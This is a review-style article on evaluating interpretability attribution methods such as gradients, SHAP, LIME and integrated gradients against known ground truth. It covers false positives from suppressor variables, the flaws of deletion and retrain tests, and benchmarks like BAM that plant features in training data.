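# Benchmarking interpretability methods against ground truth: false positives and contrast scores

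## What attribution methods claim and how they go wrong

Interpretability research studies why machine learning models produce the outputs they do. Attribution methods, which are among its most widely used tools, take a trained model and a single input and score each feature of that input (a pixel, a word, a column in a patient's record) by its importance to the output. Developers use the scores to look for faults in a model, and scientists use them to guess what the model has learned from the data. Benchmarking against ground truth means running these methods on cases where the researcher already knows which features mattered, and counting the mistakes.

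One reason to expect mistakes is that the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites an experiment in which Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. Some of this disagreement is harmless, but identifying which part requires looking at the methods themselves.

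### What a score claims

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". It predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, $f$ consists of layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure runs the network on labelled examples and adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels. Because the weights are adjusted only to match the labels, $f$ can rely on any pattern that happens to separate the classes in the training data, including patterns no person would have thought to look for.

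An attribution is a list of $d$ numbers, one per feature. For images, people usually display it as a saliency map, which highlights the high-scoring pixels. A high score is a claim that the pixel contributed to the network's class score for that image, whether or not the pixel is relevant to the true class. If a cancer detector relies on a smudge on the scanner, the map should highlight the smudge, and a map that highlights a tumour instead is wrong.

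### The methods that recur

The simplest method is the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight $w_i$ measures how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any particular image, and that function's weights are the partial derivatives. Pixel $i$'s attribution score is therefore $|\partial f / \partial x_i|$, which measures how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in the pixel.

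Two methods are close variants of this one. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. For a linear model without a constant term, these products split the output exactly among the features.

All three have trouble where the function goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, a standard building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, entirely because of $x$. But the climb is over by $x = 1$, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and the only feature there is gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a baseline input $x'$ to stand for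 "nothing there" (for images, typically a black one) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\phi_i = \bar g_i \, (x_i - x'_i), \qquad \bar g_i = \int_0^1 \partial_i f\big((1-t)\,x' + t\,x\big)\, dt$$

Here $\bar g_i$ is the average gradient for feature $i$ along that line. The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, and in the example above $x$ gets its full credit of 1. But the scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature one half. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, only the second feature has changed, so it gets all the credit. This kind of disagreement is harmless because a feature's contribution is only meaningful relative to some alternative, so neither answer is wrong.

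Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all work backwards through the layers. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU, which produces sharp maps. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each responding to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score over that grid, and the map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$, enlarged to the size of the image. LRP passes back the output score instead of the gradient. Each unit divides its share among its input units in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

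LIME and SHAP need no access to the model's internals. LIME switches off parts of the input at random and records the outputs. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to inputs closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as scores. SHAP scores feature $i$ by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. Computing it exactly for $d$ features takes on the order of $2^d$ runs of the model, so in practice people estimate it by sampling.

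TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) scores a human concept such as "striped", whereas the other methods score pixels. The user collects images that show the concept and images that do not, and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two groups. The TCAV score is the share of images of a class, such as zebras, whose class score would rise if the network's activity moved slightly in that direction. The result therefore depends on which example images the user picked. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) points out this weakness in concept methods generally.

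### False positives, false negatives and maps that look right

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a hypothetical team that trains a network to find cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. Cancer is much more common in the centre's images, which also have a small timestamp in the top-left corner, so the network may learn to predict cancer from the timestamp.

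Suppose a network that reads X-rays relies on a timestamp in the corner of the image. A saliency map that doesn't highlight the timestamp gives a false negative, because it misses a feature the network uses. The team sees no problem and deploys a model that will fail on X-rays without timestamps. Now suppose instead that the network learned real medical signs and ignores the timestamp. A map that highlights the timestamp gives a false positive, because it marks a feature that made no difference, and the team may discard a sound model. The same map of the same X-ray can be right about one network and wrong about another, so nobody can grade it by looking at the X-ray.

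People still judge attribution maps by eye. Yang and Kim (2019), who introduced the BAM benchmark in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, warn that an object's edges can look good in a map but be irrelevant to the prediction. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, give the example of a heatmap of a bird photograph. If it highlights the bird, the model may rely on the bird and the method may show this correctly. Or both may have failed, with the model relying on something else and the method highlighting the bird anyway. If it highlights the background, either the model or the method could be at fault. Researchers call a map plausible if it matches what a person would expect and faithful if it matches what the model does, and plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness. For example, SmoothGrad's maps are less noisy and easier to read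 than plain gradients, but Zhou and colleagues object that no one has established that a correct map should be smooth. Guided backpropagation gives much the same picture even after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, which Sarpong and Commey count among the strongest criticisms of it.

An experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, shows most clearly how far a plausible map can mislead. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, which made it a useful clue. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. The networks trained on the first version did use the clue. Their AUROC, a measure of how well they separate the classes (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect),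 fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. An analyst who saw a map highlight the watermark for one of these networks would be right to report a flaw.

Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, gave watermarked pixels about twice the average importance, whichever version of the training data the network had seen. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation in that score, while its role in training, as a clue or a distraction, accounted for 2 to 3%. Most of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network at all. Some of the highlighted watermarks may not be false positives, since an unfamiliar patch can disturb a network that has never seen one, and the networks trained without watermarks did get slightly worse on watermarked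 images. But the methods barely distinguished the networks that had learned the shortcut from those that had not, which is what an analyst would want to know.

### Deleting features and watching the output

Instead of relying on people to grade the maps, researchers can test them on the model. The usual procedure, the deletion test, ranks the pixels by score, replaces the top ones with something neutral such as black or the average colour, and runs the model again. A sharp drop in the class score counts as evidence of a good attribution. The insertion test does the reverse, starting from a blank or blurred image and putting the top pixels back. Both tests are still common. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) grades methods by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

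Deleting pixels to test an attribution method produces images unlike those the network saw in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters. A network that classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly fell to 0.5% accuracy when 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were blanked out. A new network trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%, so most of the information the task required was still there, and the first network had failed because the images were unfamiliar. A drop in the score after deletion may therefore reflect the importance of the deleted pixels or the unfamiliarity of the remaining image, and the test does not separate the two.

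The deletion test also has no neutral choice of filler, the value that replaces a removed feature. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods and found that the ranking changed with the filler. They also proved that this happens even in a linear model. Setting feature $i$ to zero in such a model changes the output by exactly $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value, so gradient times input puts the features in the ideal order and scores best. If random noise is added to the feature instead, the size of the change depends on $w_i$ alone, so the plain gradient scores best.

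Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. ROAR deletes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the modified images, and measures how much accuracy drops. They first tried it on toy data with 16 features, 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ordinary deletion test gave a good score to a completely wrong ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone and informative ones began to be removed. On real photographs, the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking.

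That last result doesn't show that the attributions are wrong because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is different from the original. Zhou and colleagues explain how this can mislead. Suppose the original model relies only on feature $x_1$, and the attribution correctly identifies it. If $x_1$ is deleted, a retrained model may reach the same accuracy using $x_2$, and the test then rejects a correct explanation. A retrained network can also predict the label from the shape of the deleted region, such as a bird-shaped hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses it by separating the information in the pixels from the information in the mask.

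In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) found another way that ROAR can leave useful information in an image. A patch of fur may support "cat" but support "dog" even more, in which case it lowers the probability of "cat" and gets a negative score. ROAR deletes the features with the highest scores first, so the fur stays in and the retrained network learns from it. In their example, when they deleted features by the size of the score regardless of sign, integrated gradients lowered accuracy more than random deletion did. The test, rather than the methods, may therefore explain some of the poor results from 2018, though it is hard to say how much.

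The last problem is redundancy, which would affect deletion tests even if the altered images looked normal. Suppose the X-rays can carry a stamp in each upper corner, and the network outputs "cancer" if either is present. In an image with both stamps, deleting the left one changes nothing, because the right one is enough, so the test rates the left stamp as useless. Deleting the right one as well makes the score collapse, so the right stamp gets all the credit. The results would be reversed if the right stamp were deleted first. An even split, which the Shapley value gives, seems more sensible, but deleting one feature at a time cannot produce it. Retraining does not solve the problem, because accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the clue is gone. The 63.53% accuracy from a tenth of the pixels suggests that photographs contain a lot of redundancy.

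Cai and colleagues call the underlying problem the paradox of explanation evaluation. Grading an explanation requires exact knowledge of how the model behaves, but people want explanations because they lack that knowledge. Inventing more metrics has not solved the problem, though Dembinsky and colleagues found enough of them in 362 publications to sort into 41 groups. The paradox applies when researchers take models and data as they find them. A researcher who makes the X-rays or sets the weights by hand can ensure that a successful network must have used the timestamp in the corner, or that it cannot have. An attribution map that misses the timestamp in the first case, or highlights it in the second, can then be counted as an error.

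## Deciding what counts as the correct explanation

Before building a test case, a researcher has to decide which features a correct explanation would mark as important. Under the data standard, these are the features that carry information about the label, and under the model standard, they are the features the trained model uses.

The two standards often agree. If a timestamp predicts cancer and the network relies on it, a map should highlight the timestamp under either standard. They disagree if the network relies only on the tumour, because the timestamp still carries information about the label. They also disagree when a model becomes more accurate by using a feature that carries no information about the label.

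### A useful feature that carries no information

Suppose a label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and an instrument measures it with some noise $d$ that is independent of the label. One feature is the noisy measurement, $x_1 = y + d$, and the other is the noise alone, $x_2 = d$. The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label exactly, because $(y + d) - d = y$. But $x_2$ by itself can't predict the label better than guessing, because it has the same distribution in both classes. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because a model can use it to suppress the noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) use this example to test attribution methods in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*.

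An input with $y = 1$ and $d = 2$ has $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and an output of 1. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, so gradient times input gives scores of $3$ and $-2$. The $-2$ is a false positive by the data standard, because $x_2$ is unrelated to the label. It is exactly correct by the model standard, because the output would be 3 if $x_2$ were 0, so the feature lowered the output by 2. A method that gave $x_2$ a score of zero would satisfy the data standard but produce a false negative by the model standard.

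Suppressors are common in real data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model adjusts for age anyway. In photographs, a patch of background can reveal the lighting, which helps a network interpret the object in the foreground.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how easily people could misread the scores. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified model,

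$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. A glucose reading of 133 is what the doctor should expect from a healthy patient with $C = 120$, or from a diabetic one with $C = 20$. A good model therefore predicts a lower risk of diabetes when $C$ is high, and the Shapley values for high $C$ are negative. A reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

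### The case for requiring an association with the label

Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should never mark a feature like $x_2$ as important. They propose a condition called the statistical association property, an idea that goes back to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). If a method gives feature $x_j$ a score $e_j$ that is significantly different from zero, then $x_j$ and the label must be statistically dependent:

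$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a method that meets it can still be wrong in other ways.

Their argument starts from how people use attributions. A radiologist may reject a cancer detector that highlights tissue unrelated to cancer. A scientist studying a disease may spend months on a gene because a model highlighted it. Both assume that a highlighted feature is related to the outcome. But if the feature is a suppressor, the detector may be working correctly, and the gene may have nothing to do with the disease.

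Most popular methods violate the condition. Wilming and colleagues proved this in a more general version of the example, where the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},$$

so it gives the suppressor some weight whenever the noise is correlated. If $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as that of the informative feature. Looking only at the highest-scoring features would then make matters worse.

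For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, and LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to them. LRP, integrated gradients, SHAP and several other methods also give the suppressor a non-zero score. The table shows the scores from some of these methods in the small example with $y = 1$ and $d = 2$, if $d$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
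|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, LRP, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values with conditional averages | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

SHAP, as people usually compute it, fills in a missing feature with values drawn from the whole dataset. Conditional Shapley values use only replacements that are plausible given the features that are kept. Conditioning makes the score of the suppressor $x_2$ smaller, but not zero, because $x_2$ still improves the prediction once $x_1$ is known.

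The activation pattern is the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is zero for the suppressor $x_2$. Wilming and colleagues found a few other methods that give the suppressor exactly zero, and all of them use statistics from the training data. The model alone is not enough to identify a suppressor, because weights of $1$ and $-1$ could belong to a model that subtracts noise or to one that combines two independent pieces of evidence.

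Deletion tests do not reveal the problem either. Removing $x_2$ makes the model's predictions worse, so a method that highlights $x_2$ scores well on faithfulness.

The association condition has its own weakness because it considers features one at a time. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $y = x_1 x_2$. Neither feature alone carries information about the label, but together they determine it. Taken literally, the condition would forbid a method from marking either one. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a benchmark of synthetic images, avoids this by also allowing features associated with the label "by construction".

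A purely statistical rule seems unable to allow the product and exclude the suppressor, because in both cases $x_2$ is independent of the label by itself and informative once $x_1$ is known. The difference is causal, since $x_2$ helps produce the label in the product but only contaminates a measurement of it when it is a suppressor.

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values use this difference by scoring each feature as if an experimenter had set the other features rather than merely observed them. Breakfast then scores zero, glucose keeps its positive score, and both features in the product example keep their credit. But the user has to know which variables influence which, and this is often unknown. The method is also hard to apply to images, where the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear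 Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) instead extends the activation pattern to single predictions by non-linear models.

### Whether removing correlations helps

If correlations between features cause the problem, removing them before training might prevent it. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, using five forms of whitening, a family of linear transformations meant to remove correlations from data. They ran 16 attribution methods on three kinds of classifier, which had to recognise small block shapes or combinations of them in images of 8 × 8 pixels.

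The attribution methods did worse, on average, when neighbouring background pixels were correlated than when they were independent. Three of the five transformations brought the average nearly back to the level for independent pixels, but the improvement varied considerably across attribution methods and classifiers.

The mathematical analysis ranked the transformations differently from the image tests. In the two-feature problem, the best classifier still gives the suppressor a non-zero weight after any of those same three transformations. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict linearly, brings that weight to zero, yet it was among the weakest of the five on the images. The researchers suggest that whitening can work in general only if the data contain no more independent sources of signal and noise than there are features,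 because otherwise it has to mix informative and uninformative parts. They conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection against false positives of this kind.

Even the success with two features is limited. In the small example, partial regression turns $x_1$ into $x_1 - x_2$, which is $y$. The model no longer needs $x_2$ because the preprocessing has already subtracted it. An explanation of the whole system, from raw data to prediction, would still have to include $x_2$. Whitening also requires training a new model, so it cannot correct the explanation of a model already in use.

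### The case for describing the model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) say in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that most frameworks for evaluating explanations use the model standard. They use it too, arguing that an explanation should describe how the model produces its prediction, even if the model relies on spurious correlations.

On this view the $-2$ for $x_2$ is useful information. If the sensor that records $x_2$ breaks and always reads zero, the output becomes $y + d$ and the model starts making mistakes. An engineer whose attribution map showed nothing at $x_2$ would have no reason to check that sensor, and might already have removed it to save money.

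Accounting for correlations in the data can also produce scores that are wrong about the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health records of 25,535 people. Conditional Shapley values gave some of the credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with features the model does use. This violates the Dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output.

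But it is not always clear what it means for a model to use a feature. In the small example, if $x_2$ is changed from 2 to 5 and $x_1$ stays the same, the output goes from 1 to $-2$. This edited input could not occur in real data, where $x_1 - x_2$ is always $1$ or $-1$. If the noise itself rises from 2 to 5, both features rise with it and the output stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues use a nearly identical example to question the idea of a model "using a feature".

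Researchers have the same disagreement about Shapley values. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend changing features independently of one another, because conditional averages confuse association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that this means running the model on inputs that never occur, which can give correlated features implausibly large scores.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that people who accept the model standard can still disagree about which explanation is better. They compare three measures. Sufficiency measures whether the highlighted features alone preserve the model's output, comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls without them, and infidelity measures how well the scores predict the change in output when the input changes. Any two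 of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues treat this as a sign that "reflect the model's behaviour" is an incomplete requirement, rather than as a measurement error. They argue that whoever applies the requirement has to decide which changes to the input matter, which responses count in an explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

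### Which standard suits which use

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they tested this on two. In one, a lender's model predicts whether applicants will default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the top ones to the average, and measured how much the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with Shapley values that treat features independently than with conditional ones, which can give credit to features the model ignores. An applicant who wants to know why this model refused a loan therefore needs the model standard. United States law also requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues read it as requiring those reasons to match the actual basis of the model's decision. However, Haufe and colleagues warn that changing a feature may affect the prediction without affecting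 the outcome, so a lower predicted risk doesn't mean the applicant's real risk would change.

The other application was finding genes that influence how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use only a few features from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 genes because they share credit among correlated genes. It hardly matters to a biologist which gene in a group the model used.

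Meeting the data standard is not enough for science, though. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not establish how a phenomenon works. Accuracy shows that the model's predictions match the outcomes, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model, but neither shows that the model's computation matches the process that produces the outcomes in nature. An association with the label does not show this either, so an attribution can at best suggest a hypothesis for scientists to test by other means.

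Finding shortcuts requires both standards. A timestamp is a dangerous shortcut only if it is associated with the label in the training data and the model relies on it. In their watermark study, Clark and colleagues note that relying on an unstable association can make a model fail on new data, whereas using a suppressor often improves the model. A developer who cannot tell the two apart may try to fix a model by removing a suppressor that improves its predictions.

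Audits for discrimination face a similar problem. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be correcting a test score that is biased against women. An explanation that meets the model standard shows the weight, but an auditor needs the data to find out its purpose. An auditor can also use the data to detect a model that never receives the applicant's sex but infers it from other features. Chen and colleagues suggest conditional Shapley values for this purpose. These values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, which made them wrong about body mass index but is useful here.

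### When several explanations are correct

Choosing a standard doesn't guarantee a single correct answer. When an X-ray has both stamps that can trigger the output "cancer", as in the earlier example, an explanation could reasonably name the left one, the right one or both. Naming only the left stamp gets a perfect score for sufficiency but zero for comprehensiveness, because the right stamp still triggers "cancer" when the left one is removed.

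*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves a general version of this for graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules. An explanation is fully sufficient only if it contains at least one minimal set of elements that guarantees the output. Deleting the explanation has an effect only if it overlaps with every such set. The shortest explanation and a list of all the causes are therefore different targets, and benchmark designers have to specify which one counts as correct.

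A researcher who plants a pattern in the data knows that it predicts the label, but not how much of it the network will learn to use. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes two ways a network can use less than what was planted. It may need only part of the pattern, in which case a correct explanation will not contain the rest. Or it may learn to output class A by default and check only for the pattern of class B, in which case it never uses the pattern of class A. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) points out that a good method can get a poor score if several explanations are correct and the benchmark accepts only one.

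Measuring what each feature adds to the others cannot identify the correct explanation when features duplicate each other. In an experiment in *MCIR* (2026), researchers made one feature an increasingly accurate copy of another. As the copy improved, the information unique to the original shrank, reaching zero when the copy was exact. Neither feature then adds anything to the other, so both score zero, although together they carry all the information. Choosing one to represent the pair requires a rule from outside the data.

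In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, carry the same information. Training can produce two equally good models, one relying more on $x_1$ and the other more on $x_2$. A faithful ranking has to put $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Leaving the features tied is the only way to avoid this conflict, and it makes the ranking incomplete. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties where the features are interchangeable.

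This theorem limits claims that are meant to hold after retraining, such as "income is the main predictor of default". A method can still be right about one particular model, whose weights may favour one of the two features.

Benchmark builders can allow for redundancy by treating copies of a feature as a group or by accepting any sufficient set of features. They can also penalise omissions less. In XAI-TRIS, for example, Clark and colleagues accept that a model may use only some of the informative pixels, and they chose measures that penalise false positives more than omissions. Whichever of these choices a builder makes, marking a feature as important is a mistake by either standard if the feature carries no information about the label, alone or in combination with others, and never affects the model's output.

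## Planting a known answer in the training data

Researchers most often build test cases for attribution methods by changing the training data. They add something to the images, such as a stamp or a pasted object, decide whether it will predict the label, and train an ordinary network on the result. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen image benchmarks with built-in answers, many of which work roughly this way. In BlockMNIST, for example, each image stacks a handwritten digit and a meaningless pattern, and only the digit determines the label.

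A network may ignore a feature that the researcher added or use one that the researcher called irrelevant, so the researcher also has to check what the network learned. In Decoy MNIST, another of the sixteen, each image has a digit and a grey patch in the corner. The shade of the patch depends on the digit during training but is random during testing. The review lists the shape of the digit as the correct explanation, but a network could easily learn to use the patch instead, and a map that highlighted the digit would then be wrong about that network.

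### Pasting objects into scenes

To build the BAM dataset, Yang and Kim cut objects out of photographs in MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday pictures, and pasted them into scenes from MiniPlaces, a collection of pictures of places. They used ten kinds of object, including backpacks, birds and dogs, and ten kinds of scene, including bedrooms, corn fields and bamboo forests. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene and put it at a random position. Each pairing of object and scene has 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000. They left out scenes that already contained any of the ten kinds of object, so the pasted object is the only one of those kinds in each image.

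Each image has an object label and a scene label. Yang and Kim started with two ResNet50s, a standard network design, that had already been trained to classify ordinary photographs. They trained one further to name the object and the other to name the scene, using 90% of the BAM images. If the image shows a dog in a bedroom, a correct map highlights the dog for the object network and the bedroom for the scene network.

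To confirm this, they removed either the object or the scene from the test images and measured accuracy. With ten classes, guessing gives 10%.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without an object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Removing the objects left the object network unable to classify the images but slightly improved the scene network's performance. The scene network also became more confident about most images, probably because the object had been covering a useful part of the scene.

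Yang and Kim also wanted cases where a feature's importance varies by degree. They trained ten more scene networks, each on 10,000 images with only dogs pasted in. For the first network, every bamboo forest image had a dog and no other class did. For the second, two classes had dogs, and so on up to all ten. A dog becomes less useful for identifying the scene as more classes have one, and is useless when all ten do, so each network should rely on dogs less than the one before. They checked this by testing each network on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

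| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without the dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

Removing the dog lowers accuracy by between 14 and 21 points in the first six networks and by almost nothing in the last four. Yang and Kim correctly describe this loss as generally decreasing, but it appears to shrink abruptly rather than gradually.

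The differences within each group are probably chance. A tenth of the 1,000 bamboo forest images is 100 test images, and PyPI's *BAM* page for the released software also lists bamboo forest validation sets of 100. With 100 images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The data therefore support the claim that the dog matters more to the network with three dog classes than to the one with eight, but not the claim that it matters more to the network with one dog class than to the one with five.

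### When the network doesn't need the planted feature

Zhou and colleagues object that a network may ignore a planted feature, however well it predicts the label, if the features already in the image predict the label well enough. They found this problem in an earlier dataset by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the background perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird. The background alone was supposed to be the correct explanation, but a network trained on those images could reach high accuracy using the background, the animal, or both.

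In another example, a BAM network was trained on ten classes, nine of which had dogs, so the absence of a dog identified the tenth class with certainty. If the network had relied on this clue, it would have assigned a bamboo forest without a dog to the tenth class, and its accuracy would have collapsed. But its accuracy stayed at 93%, so it apparently made little use of the clue, presumably because the scenes were easy to recognise anyway.

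Absence also makes it harder to say what a correct map should highlight. Zhou and colleagues describe images with a watermark on the top edge for positive labels and on the bottom edge for negative ones. A network can correctly predict "negative" because the top edge is empty. A map that highlights the empty edge is then correct, but a benchmark that accepts only the bottom watermark would count it as a mistake. The problem is worse in BAM, where the dog can be anywhere, so its absence has no particular location.

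In an appendix comparing their method with BAM, they raise two further problems. First, BAM's removal checks use images unlike the training images, so accuracy might fall because the images are unfamiliar. Second, a pasted object leaves its outline in the scene around it. A network could recognise a dog from the dog-shaped edge of the bedroom, and attribution just outside the dog would then be correct.

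The worry about unfamiliar images barely applies to the object network. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene contains no information about the object label, and no classifier could exceed 10% accuracy without the object. The same holds for the scene network and its scenes. Apart from the ambiguity about outlines, the design guarantees that each network uses what it is supposed to use.

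The ten dog networks have no such guarantee, because the scenes alone are enough to classify the images. Yang and Kim could reply that they claimed only that the dog is more important to some networks than to others, which they measured, and not that they knew how important it is to any one network. The measurement holds up fairly well. The network with dogs in all ten classes was trained without any dog-free images and still got 93% on them, so unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain the losses in the first six networks.

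But this means the ground truth for the dog networks comes from a deletion test, which can't distinguish a feature the network ignores from one it uses redundantly. Even the first six networks classified about four-fifths of the dogless images correctly. Before the dog was removed from those images, the network may have ignored it, or may have used both the dog and the scene when either would have been enough. Yang and Kim's model contrast score uses a difference between two networks, which can be real without showing what a correct map of a single image looks like.

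Clark and colleagues have the same difficulty in their watermark study, although chance is less of a concern because they averaged over 25 networks for each version of the data. The networks trained with the watermark as a clue still reached an AUROC of 0.86 on photographs without it, so they had also learned to recognise cats and dogs.

### Making the old features useless

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to damage the labels before planting anything. In the X-ray example, a researcher starts with images that have no timestamps. Each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. A classifier that looks only at the medical content can then be right, on average, no more often than

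$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

If $r = 0.8$, even a perfect radiologist would agree with the new labels only 80% of the time. If $r = 0.5$, the labels are coin flips and the ceiling is 50%. With more than two classes, the researcher chooses a table of probabilities for changing each label into each other label, and the ceiling is the largest number in the table.

Next, the researcher adds a timestamp to every image whose new label is "cancer". Perfect accuracy is possible again, but only for a network that uses the timestamp. If a trained network has an expected accuracy above $p^*$, it must be using the timestamp.

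A network could also exceed the ceiling by luck on a particular test set. If the test set has $N$ images, the probability that a network which ignores the timestamp reaches accuracy $p$ or better is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

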